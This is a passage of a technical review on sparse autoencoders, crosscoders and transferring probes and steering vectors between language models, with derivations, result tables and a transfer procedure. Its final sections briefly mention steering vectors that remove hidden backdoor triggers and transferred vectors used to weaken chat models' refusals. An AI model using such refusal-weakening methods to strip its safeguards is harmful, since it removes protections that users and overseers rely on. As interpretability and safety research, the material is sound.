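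The random projections leave the models in unrelated coordinate systems, so no single vector can fit two models well. But if two models had identical shared activations for an image, the shared dictionary would reconstruct the same vector for both. To reach 54%, the models must therefore use the dictionary in partly different ways. The dictionary does align them to some extent, because searching for the same image in another model's shared reconstructions worked up to a hundred times better than searching in the projected activations. The success rate was still low, and all the tests used image models.

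### Confirming a claimed difference

A feature that looks model-specific is a hypothesis, and each of the following checks can rule out a different mistake.

Researchers can check whether a feature has one meaning or several by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, some that activate it weakly, and some similar texts that don't activate it. A convincing description is not enough, because SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also produce features with plausible descriptions, as Gerasimov and colleagues point out. Jiralerspong and Bricken found features about the Falun Gong in Qwen and about Native American conflicts in Llama that were easy to interpret but had no consistent effect when used for steering.

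One way to check whether a feature is model-specific is to look for the concept in the model that supposedly lacks it. Latent scaling does this for a base model and its fine-tuned version. For unrelated models, one can train a probe on the other model's activations to distinguish texts where the feature is active from texts where it isn't. If the probe works well, the other model represents the distinction too, and the models may instead differ in how they use it.

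A feature that appears to be *shared* needs a similar check. According to *fmxcoders*, a feature in a crosscoder trained on several layers can have decoder norms spread evenly across those layers even when only one or two of them determine when it activates. The same could happen in a crosscoder trained on several models, so computing the feature from each model's activations alone would be a useful test.

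Researchers can test a feature's effect on behaviour by strengthening it (steering) and removing it (ablation), in both directions if possible, on prompts that played no part in finding it. Random directions of the same length provide a null baseline. Steering shows that a direction *can* change the behaviour, while ablation is better evidence that the model normally relies on it. It also helps to test whether the two unmodified models behave differently.

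It helps to retrain the dictionary with at least two other random seeds and report how many runs contain the feature. Matching features across runs by their activations is safer than matching them by label, since two features with the same label can respond to different texts.

**A null crosscoder.** *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, trains a second crosscoder as a control and accepts a result only if the real one has at least twice as many specific features. To compare two models, one could train the control on a model and a randomly rotated copy of itself. Both have the same features, so every "model-specific" feature in the control is false. This control can also reveal errors in the method for designs such as the dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves places for model-specific features and fills them whatever the models are. *Transcoder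 Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes that many of the features in those places turn out to be shared concepts. Since the real crosscoder and the control have the same number of reserved places, the comparison for this design should count only the features that pass the other checks.

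## Moving a trained sparse autoencoder to another model

Crosscoders and shared dictionaries require training on several models together. Often one model already has a good SAE with labelled features, and converting it for a second model might take less compute than training a new one. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen et al., NeurIPS 2025) presents a way to do this with a pair of affine maps.

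### Two maps trained together

Let A be the smaller model, which has the SAE, and B the larger one. One map goes up from A to B and the other goes down from B to A:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A)=h_AP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow,\qquad T_\downarrow(h_B)=h_BP_\downarrow+b_\downarrow .$$

Two maps fitted separately by least squares don't undo each other, so Chen and colleagues train both at once, on the loss

$$\|T_\uparrow(h_A)-h_B\|^2+\|T_\downarrow(h_B)-h_A\|^2+\alpha\|T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A))-h_A\|^2+\alpha\|T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B))-h_B\|^2 .$$

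The first two terms reward accurate maps, and the last two penalise round trips that don't return to the starting point. The penalty's strength, $\alpha$, was set to 1 after several values were tried.

To test the maps, they used them as stitches and measured the next-token loss on web text, in nats:

| Models A and B | A alone | B alone | A into B | B into A | A to B and back | B to A and back |
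|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to normal and limited by the weaker model. That description fits GPT-2, where the medium model has almost exactly the small model's loss when it runs on the small model's activations. In the other two pairs, the stitched networks had higher loss than either model alone, whichever direction the activations were transferred. Gemma-2-9B's loss rose by 0.92 when it ran on activations from the 2B model, so the typical probability it gave to the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.5.

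The round trips raised the loss much less. Sending the 9B model's activations through the 2B model's narrower space and back raised it by only 0.30, so width is not the main obstacle for this pair. More likely, the 2B model's activations lack information that the 9B model's later layers use, or contain it in a form that an affine map cannot convert.

### The transferred SAE in closed form

To use A's SAE on an activation $h_B$ from model B, map the activation down, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Writing this out with the encoder and decoder defined earlier gives

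$$\Big(\sigma\big((h_BP_\downarrow+b_\downarrow)W_e+b_e\big)W_d+b_d\Big)P_\uparrow+b_\uparrow .$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\sigma\big(h_B\,[P_\downarrow W_e]+[b_\downarrow W_e+b_e]\big)\,[W_dP_\uparrow]+[b_dP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow].$$

This has the same form as an ordinary SAE. The four brackets are its encoder matrix, encoder offset, decoder matrix and decoder offset, so after computing them once we no longer need model A or the maps. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ stays the same.

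The encoder directions go through the down map and the decoder directions through the up map. Suppose, as in the four-input example, that model B stretches A's first axis threefold, so $P_\uparrow=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and $P_\downarrow=\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac13,1)$. A feature in A has the encoder direction (0.5, 0.5) and the decoder direction (1, 1), and it reconstructs the activation (1, 1) exactly. In B its encoder direction becomes (1/6, 1/2) and its decoder direction (3, 1). The matching activation in B is (3, 1), so the feature's activation is $3/6+1/2=1$ and its reconstruction is (3, 1), which is also exact. The encoder and decoder directions, which were parallel in A, are 53° apart in B.

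The transferred SAE's encoder matrix $P_\downarrow W_e$ and decoder matrix $W_dP_\uparrow$ cannot have a higher rank than the maps they contain. For GPT-2, the encoder directions therefore lie in a subspace of at most 768 dimensions within B's 1,024-dimensional activation space, and the decoder directions lie in another, however many features the SAE has. If B's activation changes only at right angles to the encoder subspace, the feature activations and the reconstruction stay the same. Further training helps because it can move the directions out of these subspaces.

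Before further training, the transferred SAEs performed much worse than the originals did in their own models. The rise in loss is the increase in next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

| From A to B | Unexplained variance, original in A | Unexplained variance, transferred to B | Rise in loss, original in A | Rise in loss, transferred to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
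| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues offer the limited rank as a partial explanation, but it seems to explain little for GPT-2. Mapping activations from B to A and back is subject to the same limit but raises the loss by only 0.04 nats, and the original SAE raises it by 0.08 in its own model. These increases need not add up, but the observed 0.96 is far more than their sum. The SAE probably reconstructs mapped activations less well than A's own. The round-trip penalty may contribute to this, because it encourages the down map to store details of B's activations in directions that A hardly uses. The up map can recover those details, but an SAE trained on A has not learned to reconstruct them. For Gemma, the two increases sum to 0.80, close to the observed 0.85.

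### Using it as a starting point

A transferred SAE is more useful as the starting point for training a new one. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M from transferred weights and from random weights. Starting from transferred weights took 30–50% less computation to reach about 90% explained variance, even after including the computation for fitting the maps. Fitting the maps took about 1% as much computation as a full training run of a 32,768-feature SAE. They repeated the experiment with the GPT-2 pair and got similar results.

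Transfer saves computation only if an SAE already exists for the smaller model. Training one on Pythia-70M took about two thirds as much computation as training one on Pythia-160M, so doing it only for the transfer would use more computation than it saves. Small dictionaries take so little computation to train that the maps use more than the transfer would otherwise save.

The advantage may also shrink in long training runs. In rough fits to the Pythia results, the reconstruction error fell with computation $C$ as $C^{-0.16}$ when training started from random weights, but only as $C^{-0.14}$ when it started from transferred ones. For GPT-2, the exponents were −0.15 and −0.10. The curves should eventually meet, but the fits are too rough to predict where.

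Dead features, which never activate, also tend to carry over. The larger dictionaries had more of them after a transferred start than after a random one, although Chen and colleagues had switched off the loss term that normally revives such features. However, decoder directions moved less during training from a transferred start. This could make features easier to match between the two models, since separately trained SAEs differ a lot.

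### Which features travel

Chen and colleagues compared each feature's role in models A and B. For every token, they multiplied the feature's activation by the amount its decoder direction adds to the score of the actual next token, then correlated these products between the models. A feature that activates in the same places and promotes the same words in both models gets a high correlation.

They also divided the features into structural and semantic ones. A language model rewrote each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but replacing the content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". Features that activated on the original and all five rewrites, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural, and the rest counted as semantic.

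Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings and keep similar directions for grammar. A simpler explanation they also raise is that structural features activate more often, so mapping their directions accurately reduces squared error the most. Comparing structural and semantic features that activate equally often would help separate the two explanations. The categories are also noisy, since a feature for the word "But" counts as structural if every rewrite keeps that word.

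A few features with known functions kept those functions after the transfer. Two features in GPT-2 small adjust how confident the predictions are while hardly affecting which token scores highest, and both kept their unusual geometry. Another feature effectively switches off an attention head by making it attend to the start of the text. In GPT-2 medium, it did the same to one head but had the opposite effect on another.

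### Probes and languages

The maps can transfer single directions too. Chen and colleagues chose between 1 and 50 SAE features that best separated the two classes in a dataset, and trained a probe on them in Pythia-70M. They then applied the same probe to the transferred features in Pythia-160M, where it did much better than a random-feature baseline, averaged over eight datasets. It did poorly on the code and language datasets, but retraining it on the same features brought it close to the native baseline, so the features still carried the information even where the original weights did not fit them. Probes transferred on the full activation did about as well as native ones, without being retrained.

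For steering, they computed a direction for each of 20 European languages in Gemma-2-2B and 9B, then tested whether it made the model answer English prompts in that language. Without steering, at most 1% of answers were in the target language. The table shows the percentage with steering, for a selection of languages:

| Language | 2B, native vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
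|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese kept at least 80% of the native effect in the transfer from the larger model to the smaller one. Nine other languages, including Czech, Hungarian, Finnish and Latvian, kept 15% or less.

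Transfer worked better for languages that are common in OpenWebText, the text used to fit the maps. Czech, one of the rarer languages, transferred poorly even though native Czech vectors worked reasonably well in both models, which suggests that both have a direction for it. The maps were probably fit on too little Czech to transfer that direction correctly, in which case fitting them on multilingual text should help.

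The results for the 9B model need more caution. Its native vectors failed for nine languages, including French and Italian, where the transferred vectors worked well. The nine language codes are consecutive in alphabetical order, from French (fr) to Romanian (ro), which looks more like a fault in the experiment than a fact about the languages. The comparison for this model therefore makes transfer look better than it is.

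In all these experiments, the two models in each pair came from the same family and used the same tokenizer, and no model had more than 9 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues measured the saving in computation only for the two smallest pairs.

### Reusing an SAE after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and usually keeps much the same coordinates, so one can try the base model's SAE without any map. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, did this at a middle layer of three models and compared the result with an SAE trained on the chat model:

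| Chat model | Rise in loss, chat SAE | Rise in loss, base SAE | Variance explained, chat SAE | Variance explained, base SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 69% | 61% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 0.43 | 0.24 | 76% | 59% |
| Gemma v1 2B | 0.06 | 6.99 | 79% | Below zero |

The base SAE worked almost as well as the native one for Mistral. For Qwen, it reconstructed the activations less accurately than the native SAE but did less damage to the model's predictions. It was useless for Gemma, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount. Comparing the weights first is therefore an easy way to spot models where the transfer might fail.

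The table excludes tokens with extremely large activations (fewer than 1% of all tokens), such as the marker that begins each text. With these included, the base SAE explained only 32% of the variance in the Mistral chat model. Training it on 5 million more tokens raised this to 65%, close to the 69% that the chat SAE explained after training on 800 million. Kissane and colleagues didn't check whether the updated SAE's features were as easy to interpret.

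Later results mostly agree. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. SAEs trained on the base version worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version directly, except at the deepest layer. *SAEPO* (2026) kept one SAE fixed while training Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Of the 1,000 features active most often before training, 94–97% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards.

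Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, can reduce an SAE's accuracy more. According to *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), the official SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model. Pruning half the weights raised this to 2.4% if the method took typical activations into account, and to 7.7% if it just removed the smallest weights. For Gemma 2 2B, removing the smallest half raised the unexplained variance from 27% to 53%.

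An old SAE can reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations well and still miss what fine-tuning changed. It has no feature dedicated to a concept that is new in the fine-tuned model, and missing a rare concept adds little to the average error. A crosscoder of the kind Minder and colleagues trained is better for finding such changes.

### Reuse across model families

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, mapped four models from different families into a common space and trained one SAE there. They added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by fitting only its own maps into and out of the space. On the same text, OLMo shared about 24 of the SAE's 32 active features with each of the other models, about as many as the original four shared with one another.

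The common SAE was less accurate than native ones. It raised OLMo's loss by 0.40 nats, compared with 0.13 for a native SAE, and raised the other models' losses by two to six times as much as their native SAEs did. Kim and colleagues say the common SAE keeps 94–99% of the native SAEs' usefulness, but they use a scale on which replacing the whole activation with zeros scores zero. That replacement raises the loss so much that almost any SAE would score well.

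They also selected the models for compatibility. Before training, they fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B and tested whether the map could find the matching text among 4,096. The maps for four candidates succeeded at least 98% of the time. The maps for the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, succeeded less than 5% of the time, and they excluded those models.

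A linear map may be too restrictive for such models. Ognev and colleagues trained their shared dictionary without Gemma-3-1B and then added that model in two ways. The first, similar to the method of Chen and colleagues, linearly aligned its activations with those of a model already in the dictionary and explained 69% as much variance as a native SAE. The second trained a new encoder and decoder for the existing features and explained 98% as much. For Qwen3.5-2B, whose architecture differs from that of the original models, the figures were 67% and 97%. For an instruction-tuned Llama model, the explained variance matched that of its native SAE.

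However, the second method trains as many weights as a native SAE has. Each feature keeps its identity and label, so the method mainly reduces the work of labelling. Even this benefit is limited so far, because only 17% of the shared features had a description that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for clarity in any of the original four models. Those descriptions had an average clarity score of 0.85 across all four.

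If the aim is only to label the features of an existing SAE, it may be enough to map its decoder directions into a larger model trained to describe features in words. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model described features from a 1-billion-parameter model better than the smaller model's own describer did. There was no gain for a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Reuse, adapt or train afresh

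In most cases, a short test can show whether an existing SAE works well enough in the target model. The test involves running the SAE in the target model on about 100,000 tokens of the kind of text it will be used for, including the chat formatting and the first token of each text. The resulting rise in loss can then be compared with the rise the SAE causes in the model it was trained on.

- Reuse the SAE as it is if the target is a fine-tuned or lightly pruned version of the source, the two rises are similar, and the aim is to track features that the SAE already has. Test each layer separately, especially the deepest.
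- Use it as a starting point if the target is a fine-tuned version in which the SAE works on most tokens but fails on some. A few million tokens of further training may be enough. For a larger model in the same family, convert the weights with the two maps first, provided that the smaller model's SAE already exists and the new dictionary is large.
- Train afresh if the dictionary is small, if fine-tuning has changed the weights a lot, or if the models come from different families. When labels need to match across families, train a new encoder and decoder for an existing shared dictionary instead.

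## The rules for moving a probe and a steering vector

A probe detects a feature in the activation, like an SAE's encoder direction, while a steering vector is added to the activation, like a decoder direction. Moving them to another model therefore requires different maps. Using the wrong map is an easy mistake to miss because the result still has the right dimension.

### Deriving the rules

Suppose we have fitted affine maps in both directions between a source model A and a target model B:

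$$h_B\approx h_AM_{A\to B}+b_{A\to B},\qquad h_A\approx h_BM_{B\to A}+b_{B\to A}.$$

A steering vector $v$ is a displacement, which takes an activation from $h_A$ to $h_A+v$. To find the matching displacement in B, we map both points and subtract:

$$\big[(h_A+v)M_{A\to B}+b_{A\to B}\big]-\big[h_AM_{A\to B}+b_{A\to B}\big]=vM_{A\to B}.$$

The offset cancels, so the steering rule is $v_B=v_AM_{A\to B}$.

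A probe is a function of the activation. To use A's probe $w_A$ on an activation from B, we first convert that activation to A's coordinates, which takes the reverse map:

$$(h_BM_{B\to A}+b_{B\to A})\cdot w_A+c=h_B\cdot\big(w_AM_{B\to A}^{\top}\big)+\big(b_{B\to A}\cdot w_A+c\big).$$

The probe rule is therefore $w_B=w_AM_{B\to A}^{\top}$. The offset doesn't cancel here, but it only shifts the probe's threshold. Chen and colleagues used both rules for their transfers, and Sadeghi and Becker derive them in this form.

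With ridge regression, the probe rule has a simple interpretation. If $X$ and $Y$ are the centred activations of A and B, the new probe is

$$M_{B\to A}w_A^{\top}=(Y^{\top}Y+\lambda I)^{-1}Y^{\top}(Xw_A^{\top}),$$

which is what we would get by training a ridge regression to predict A's probe scores from B's activations. Someone with a single probe to move can do exactly that on unlabelled text and skip the full map.

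The two rules agree if the map is a rotation or reflection $Q$, because the reverse map is then $Q^{\top}$, and transposing it gives $Q$. If the map also scales every vector by the same factor $s$, the forward map is $sQ$ and the transposed reverse map is $Q/s$, so the results differ in length but not in direction. The rules disagree if the map stretches some directions more than others, or if the two maps were fitted separately and so don't undo each other.

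### The four inputs once more

In the four-input example, B stretches A's first axis threefold, so $M_{A\to B}=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and $M_{B\to A}=\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac13,1)$. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (1/3, 1). The table shows what the probe reads under each rule, with a fifth input added:

| Activation in A | Score in A | Activation in B | Score in B, probe rule | Score in B, steering rule |
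|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) | 1 | 9 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | (−3, 0) | −1 | −9 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | (1.5, −1) | −0.5 | 3.5 |

Using the steering rule to move the probe applies the stretch twice, once in the activation and once in the probe, so the first axis gets nine times the weight it should. A small test might not reveal the mistake, because all four original inputs still land on the correct side of zero and only the fifth lands on the wrong side.

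Moving a steering vector with the probe's rule weakens it. Adding (1/3, 1) in B has the same effect as adding (1/9, 1) in A, so the push along the first axis is a ninth of its intended size. With the correct rules, the steering vector raises the probe's score by the same amount in both models: $(1,1)\cdot(1,1)=2$ in A and $(3,1)\cdot(\tfrac13,1)=2$ in B.

### Why the best probe is not the best steering vector

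A concept's best probe and best steering vector can differ even within one model. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 2 higher for positive reviews than for negative ones but also rises with the length of the review, while the second coordinate reflects only length. The difference between the two class means is (2, 0), but (1, −1) is a better probe because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the effect of length. If length and the remaining noise each have a variance of 1, this raises the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92. But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second coordinate, which is unrelated to sentiment and which later layers may use for something else.

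In general, if $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class, the best linear probe for Gaussian classes with equal covariance is the discriminant

$$w=\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

It gives less weight than the mean difference does to directions in which the activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label, as *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) explains. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), an early study of true and false statements, found that mean-difference directions influenced a model's outputs more than logistic regression probes did, though the two were similarly accurate.

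#### Turning a probe into a steering vector

Multiplying the discriminant by the overall covariance of the activations gives the mean difference, up to a scale factor. In the review example with equal classes, that covariance has rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, 0). Brain-imaging researchers use the same conversion to interpret classifiers. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* describes it as turning a backward model, which decodes a signal from the data, into a forward model of how the signal produces the data.

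The conversion is also consistent with the transfer rules. If the map between the models is exact, two procedures give the same steering vector for B. We can convert a probe in A and move the result by the steering rule, or move the probe by the probe rule and convert it with B's covariance. This suggests a way to get a steering vector for B when only A's probe is available, though Sadeghi and Becker did not test it.

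Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, propose another conversion, based on how the model uses its activations. They call adding a probe to an activation a "basic type mismatch". Their method, dual steering, works at the last layer. It averages the vectors that represent the possible outputs, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, adds the probe to that average, and then finds the activation that produces the new average. They prove that, of all activations with a given probe score, this one gives predictions with the smallest KL divergence from the original predictions.

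In a test on Gemma-3-4B that steered verbs towards the third person, ordinary steering moved a lot of probability to the unrelated token "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it from words such as "maintain" to "maintains". The result is exact only at the last layer. At a middle layer, *FishBack* (2026) replaces the last layer's geometry $H$ with $J^{\top}HJ$, where $J$ describes how a small change at the middle layer changes the final activation.

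### Comparing directions at a fixed side effect

A strong enough push in almost any direction changes a model's behaviour, so a fair comparison between steering vectors must account for their side effects. Sadeghi and Becker measure these on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. For each sentence, they compute the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions without and with steering, then average the results to get $K$.

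They steer by adding $a\|h\|w$ to the activation $h$, where $w$ has length 1 and $a$ is the strength. For each model and concept, the budget is the $K$ that the model's own mean difference produces at a standard strength, and they estimate every direction's effect at that budget. At small strengths, $K$ grows with the square of the strength, so they interpolate linearly in $\sqrt K$. Suppose a direction has an effect of 0.3 at $K=0.0004$ and 0.7 at $K=0.0036$, and the budget is 0.0016. The square root of the budget is 0.04, halfway between the other two square roots, 0.02 and 0.06, so the estimated effect is 0.5.

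Using equal strength instead of equal $K$ would have worked poorly, because $a=0.1$ produced a side effect about 100 times larger in Gemma than in the other models. But equal $K$ guarantees equal disruption only for the next token of neutral text. The disruption could still differ on the task itself or over a long answer.

### Probing and steering within three models

Sadeghi and Becker studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all instruction-tuned, at a layer about 44% of the way through. The concepts were truthfulness, from the TruthfulQA question set, and sentiment, from 2,000 Yelp reviews. They tested a series of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference:

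$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

A small $\lambda$ adjusts strongly for the covariance, and a very large one gives the mean difference. The added term is also necessary in practice, because $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Here $\lambda$ is expressed as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension.

Probes worked best near $\lambda=\tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, which was closer to the mean difference than the best setting for probes in all six combinations of model and concept. Repeating the test at ten depths gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 cases.

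For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the result depended on whether the probes were fitted on the same texts used as steering prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted the probes on longer texts, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27–56% better. When they used the same texts for both, the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ had only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect, and intermediate directions kept their advantage only in Qwen.

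The difference between probing and steering is clearest in Gemma. Its mean-difference vector for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596 as a probe, close to chance, but steering along it still worked.

### Transfer between the three models

For each of the six ordered pairs of models, Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps in both directions on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, none about the concepts. They moved probes with the probe rule and mean differences with the steering rule. The table gives each result as a percentage of the native baseline, based on how far AUROC exceeds 0.5 for probes and on the size of the effect at the same side effect for steering.

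| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes kept 81–91% of their performance and steering vectors 44–93% of their effect. The probe kept more in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to call a role shared if the probe or vector kept at least 80%, and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By these criteria, however, only the probe's role was shared in one case, both roles were shared in two, and nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering vector kept between 50% and 80% of its effect.

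The gap is also smaller than it looks, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. If a native probe scores 0.97 and the transferred one separates the classes by a third less, the transferred probe still scores about 0.90, which counts as keeping 84% of the native probe's margin over chance. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation itself, in standard deviations, the probes kept 65–79% of it and beat steering in nine of the 12 cases instead of 11. The 12 cases are also far from independent, because they all involve the same three models.

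A third concept, being unable to answer a question correctly, gives somewhat better evidence because the native probes scored further below the maximum. Transferred probes kept 89–96% of their above-chance AUROC. Transferred steering vectors produced 30–79% of the increase in "I don't know" answers that native vectors did, on questions the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Probes also transferred better than steering vectors in all six pairs when measured by separation.

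#### Is the loss in the models or in the maps?

Sadeghi and Becker think models tend to agree more on how a concept is detected than on how it is changed, but they acknowledge that the maps may partly explain these results. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance on held-out neutral text but only 13–47% on the concept texts. A poor map probably harms steering more than probing, since a probe needs only one accurate number per text, while a steering vector needs the right direction in all of the target's coordinates. Much of the loss may be avoidable, because Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, 2026) raised the transferred effect of a refusal direction from 54% to 102% of the native effect by adding unlabelled prompts of the relevant kind to the fitting data.

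The effect also depends on which vector is moved. For sentiment, moving the source's direction at $10\tau$ had a stronger effect than moving its mean difference in all six pairs, reaching 79–120% of the effect of the target's own mean difference. For truthfulness, it did better in only two pairs.

#### What happens under the wrong rule

Using the wrong rule did the most damage when Gemma was involved:

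| What was moved | Correct rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, into Gemma | 86 to 91% | −10 to 17% |
| Probe, into Llama or Qwen | 81 to 91% | 62 to 87% |
| Steering vector, from Gemma | 62 to 81% | −13 to 7% |
| Steering vector, from Llama or Qwen | 44 to 93% | 21 to 85% |

The two rules are the same for a Procrustes map. This map moved probes about as well as the probe rule did in 10 of the 12 cases, but it did worse for sentiment probes moved into Gemma (57% and 76%). Sadeghi and Becker didn't test it for steering.

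A mean difference used as a *probe* is a special case because either rule can make sense. The probe rule reproduces the scores that the mean difference gave in the source. The steering rule estimates the target's own mean difference, so it works only if that difference is a good probe in the target, which it isn't in Gemma. Armstrong and colleagues moved their sentiment probes by mapping the source's activations into the target and recomputing the difference of means there, which is the same as the steering rule apart from some rescaling.

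### A procedure for a transfer

1. **Choose the rule by the intended use.** If the target will add the vector to its activations, use the steering rule, and if it will compute a score, use the probe rule. To steer, start from a mean difference or a direction close to it, not from the best probe.
2. **Fit and check the maps.** Include unlabelled texts about the concept, in the format the target will see, and measure the explained variance on held-out concept texts as well as neutral ones.
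3. **Move the vector.** Leave out the offset for a steering vector. For a probe, add $b_{B\to A}\cdot w_A$ to the constant.
4. **Renormalise and recalibrate.** Scale the steering vector to length 1, because ridge shrinks uncertain directions and makes the mapped length unreliable. Then set the strength in the target. Chen and colleagues compute the average component $\bar z$ along the vector in the target's activations on texts that show the concept, and steer with $h'=h+(\bar z-h\cdot v)v$. A probe needs a new threshold, set on the target's own harmless or neutral texts, since ridge also pulls its scores towards their mean.
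5. **Compare with baselines.** Build a native vector or probe if labels are available. For chance level, use random directions in the target and a random source direction sent through the same map, as Armstrong and colleagues do. Murphy and Brostow also use a map fitted on shuffled pairs. A low cosine similarity with the native vector doesn't prove failure: two sentiment vectors moved into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own but 70–72% of its effect.
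6. **Measure side effects.** Compute $K$ on unrelated text for the transferred, native and random vectors, and compare their effects at the same $K$. For a model that writes long answers, read some steered answers to unrelated prompts as well, because $K$ covers only the next token.

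## How well transferred steering vectors work

A fair test compares the effect of a transferred steering vector with the effects of no steering, a vector derived from the target model itself, and random vectors. Not every study reports all three comparisons, which explains some of the disagreement about how well transfer works.

### The first studies

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors that remove backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used a small model's vectors to steer a larger one. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors for eleven concepts among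 three chat models.

| | Oozeer and colleagues | Bello and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Mainly a nonlinear autoencoder | Affine | Least squares |
| Fitted on | Each task's own data | 10 million tokens of general text, with some chat data for chat models | The texts that define each concept |
| Models | Llama, Qwen and Gemma, up to 3 billion parameters | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B |
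| Behaviours | Backdoors, including ones tied to useful knowledge | Writing in French, mentioning dogs, multiple-choice answers | Sycophancy, happiness, fear and others |

All three found that transfer works. Some studies in this area also test it by weakening a chat model's refusals, with mostly positive results.

#### Is an affine map enough?

Bello and colleagues conclude that an affine map is enough to transfer steering vectors, at least between models with the same tokenizer and similar training data. They report that Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with affine maps. The two studies used different models, different data to fit the maps and different measures of success.

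Later results make some of these explanations less likely. Armstrong and colleagues fitted linear maps among 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. When the fitting data included prompts of the relevant kind, transfer worked as well between families as within them. Maps fitted only on such prompts also did well, so fitting on task data alone need not be a problem. On general text, linear and nonlinear maps both kept 54% of the native steering effect. But none of these models had a backdoor, which may be harder to remove with a linearly mapped vector. How Oozeer and colleagues fitted their affine maps could also matter.

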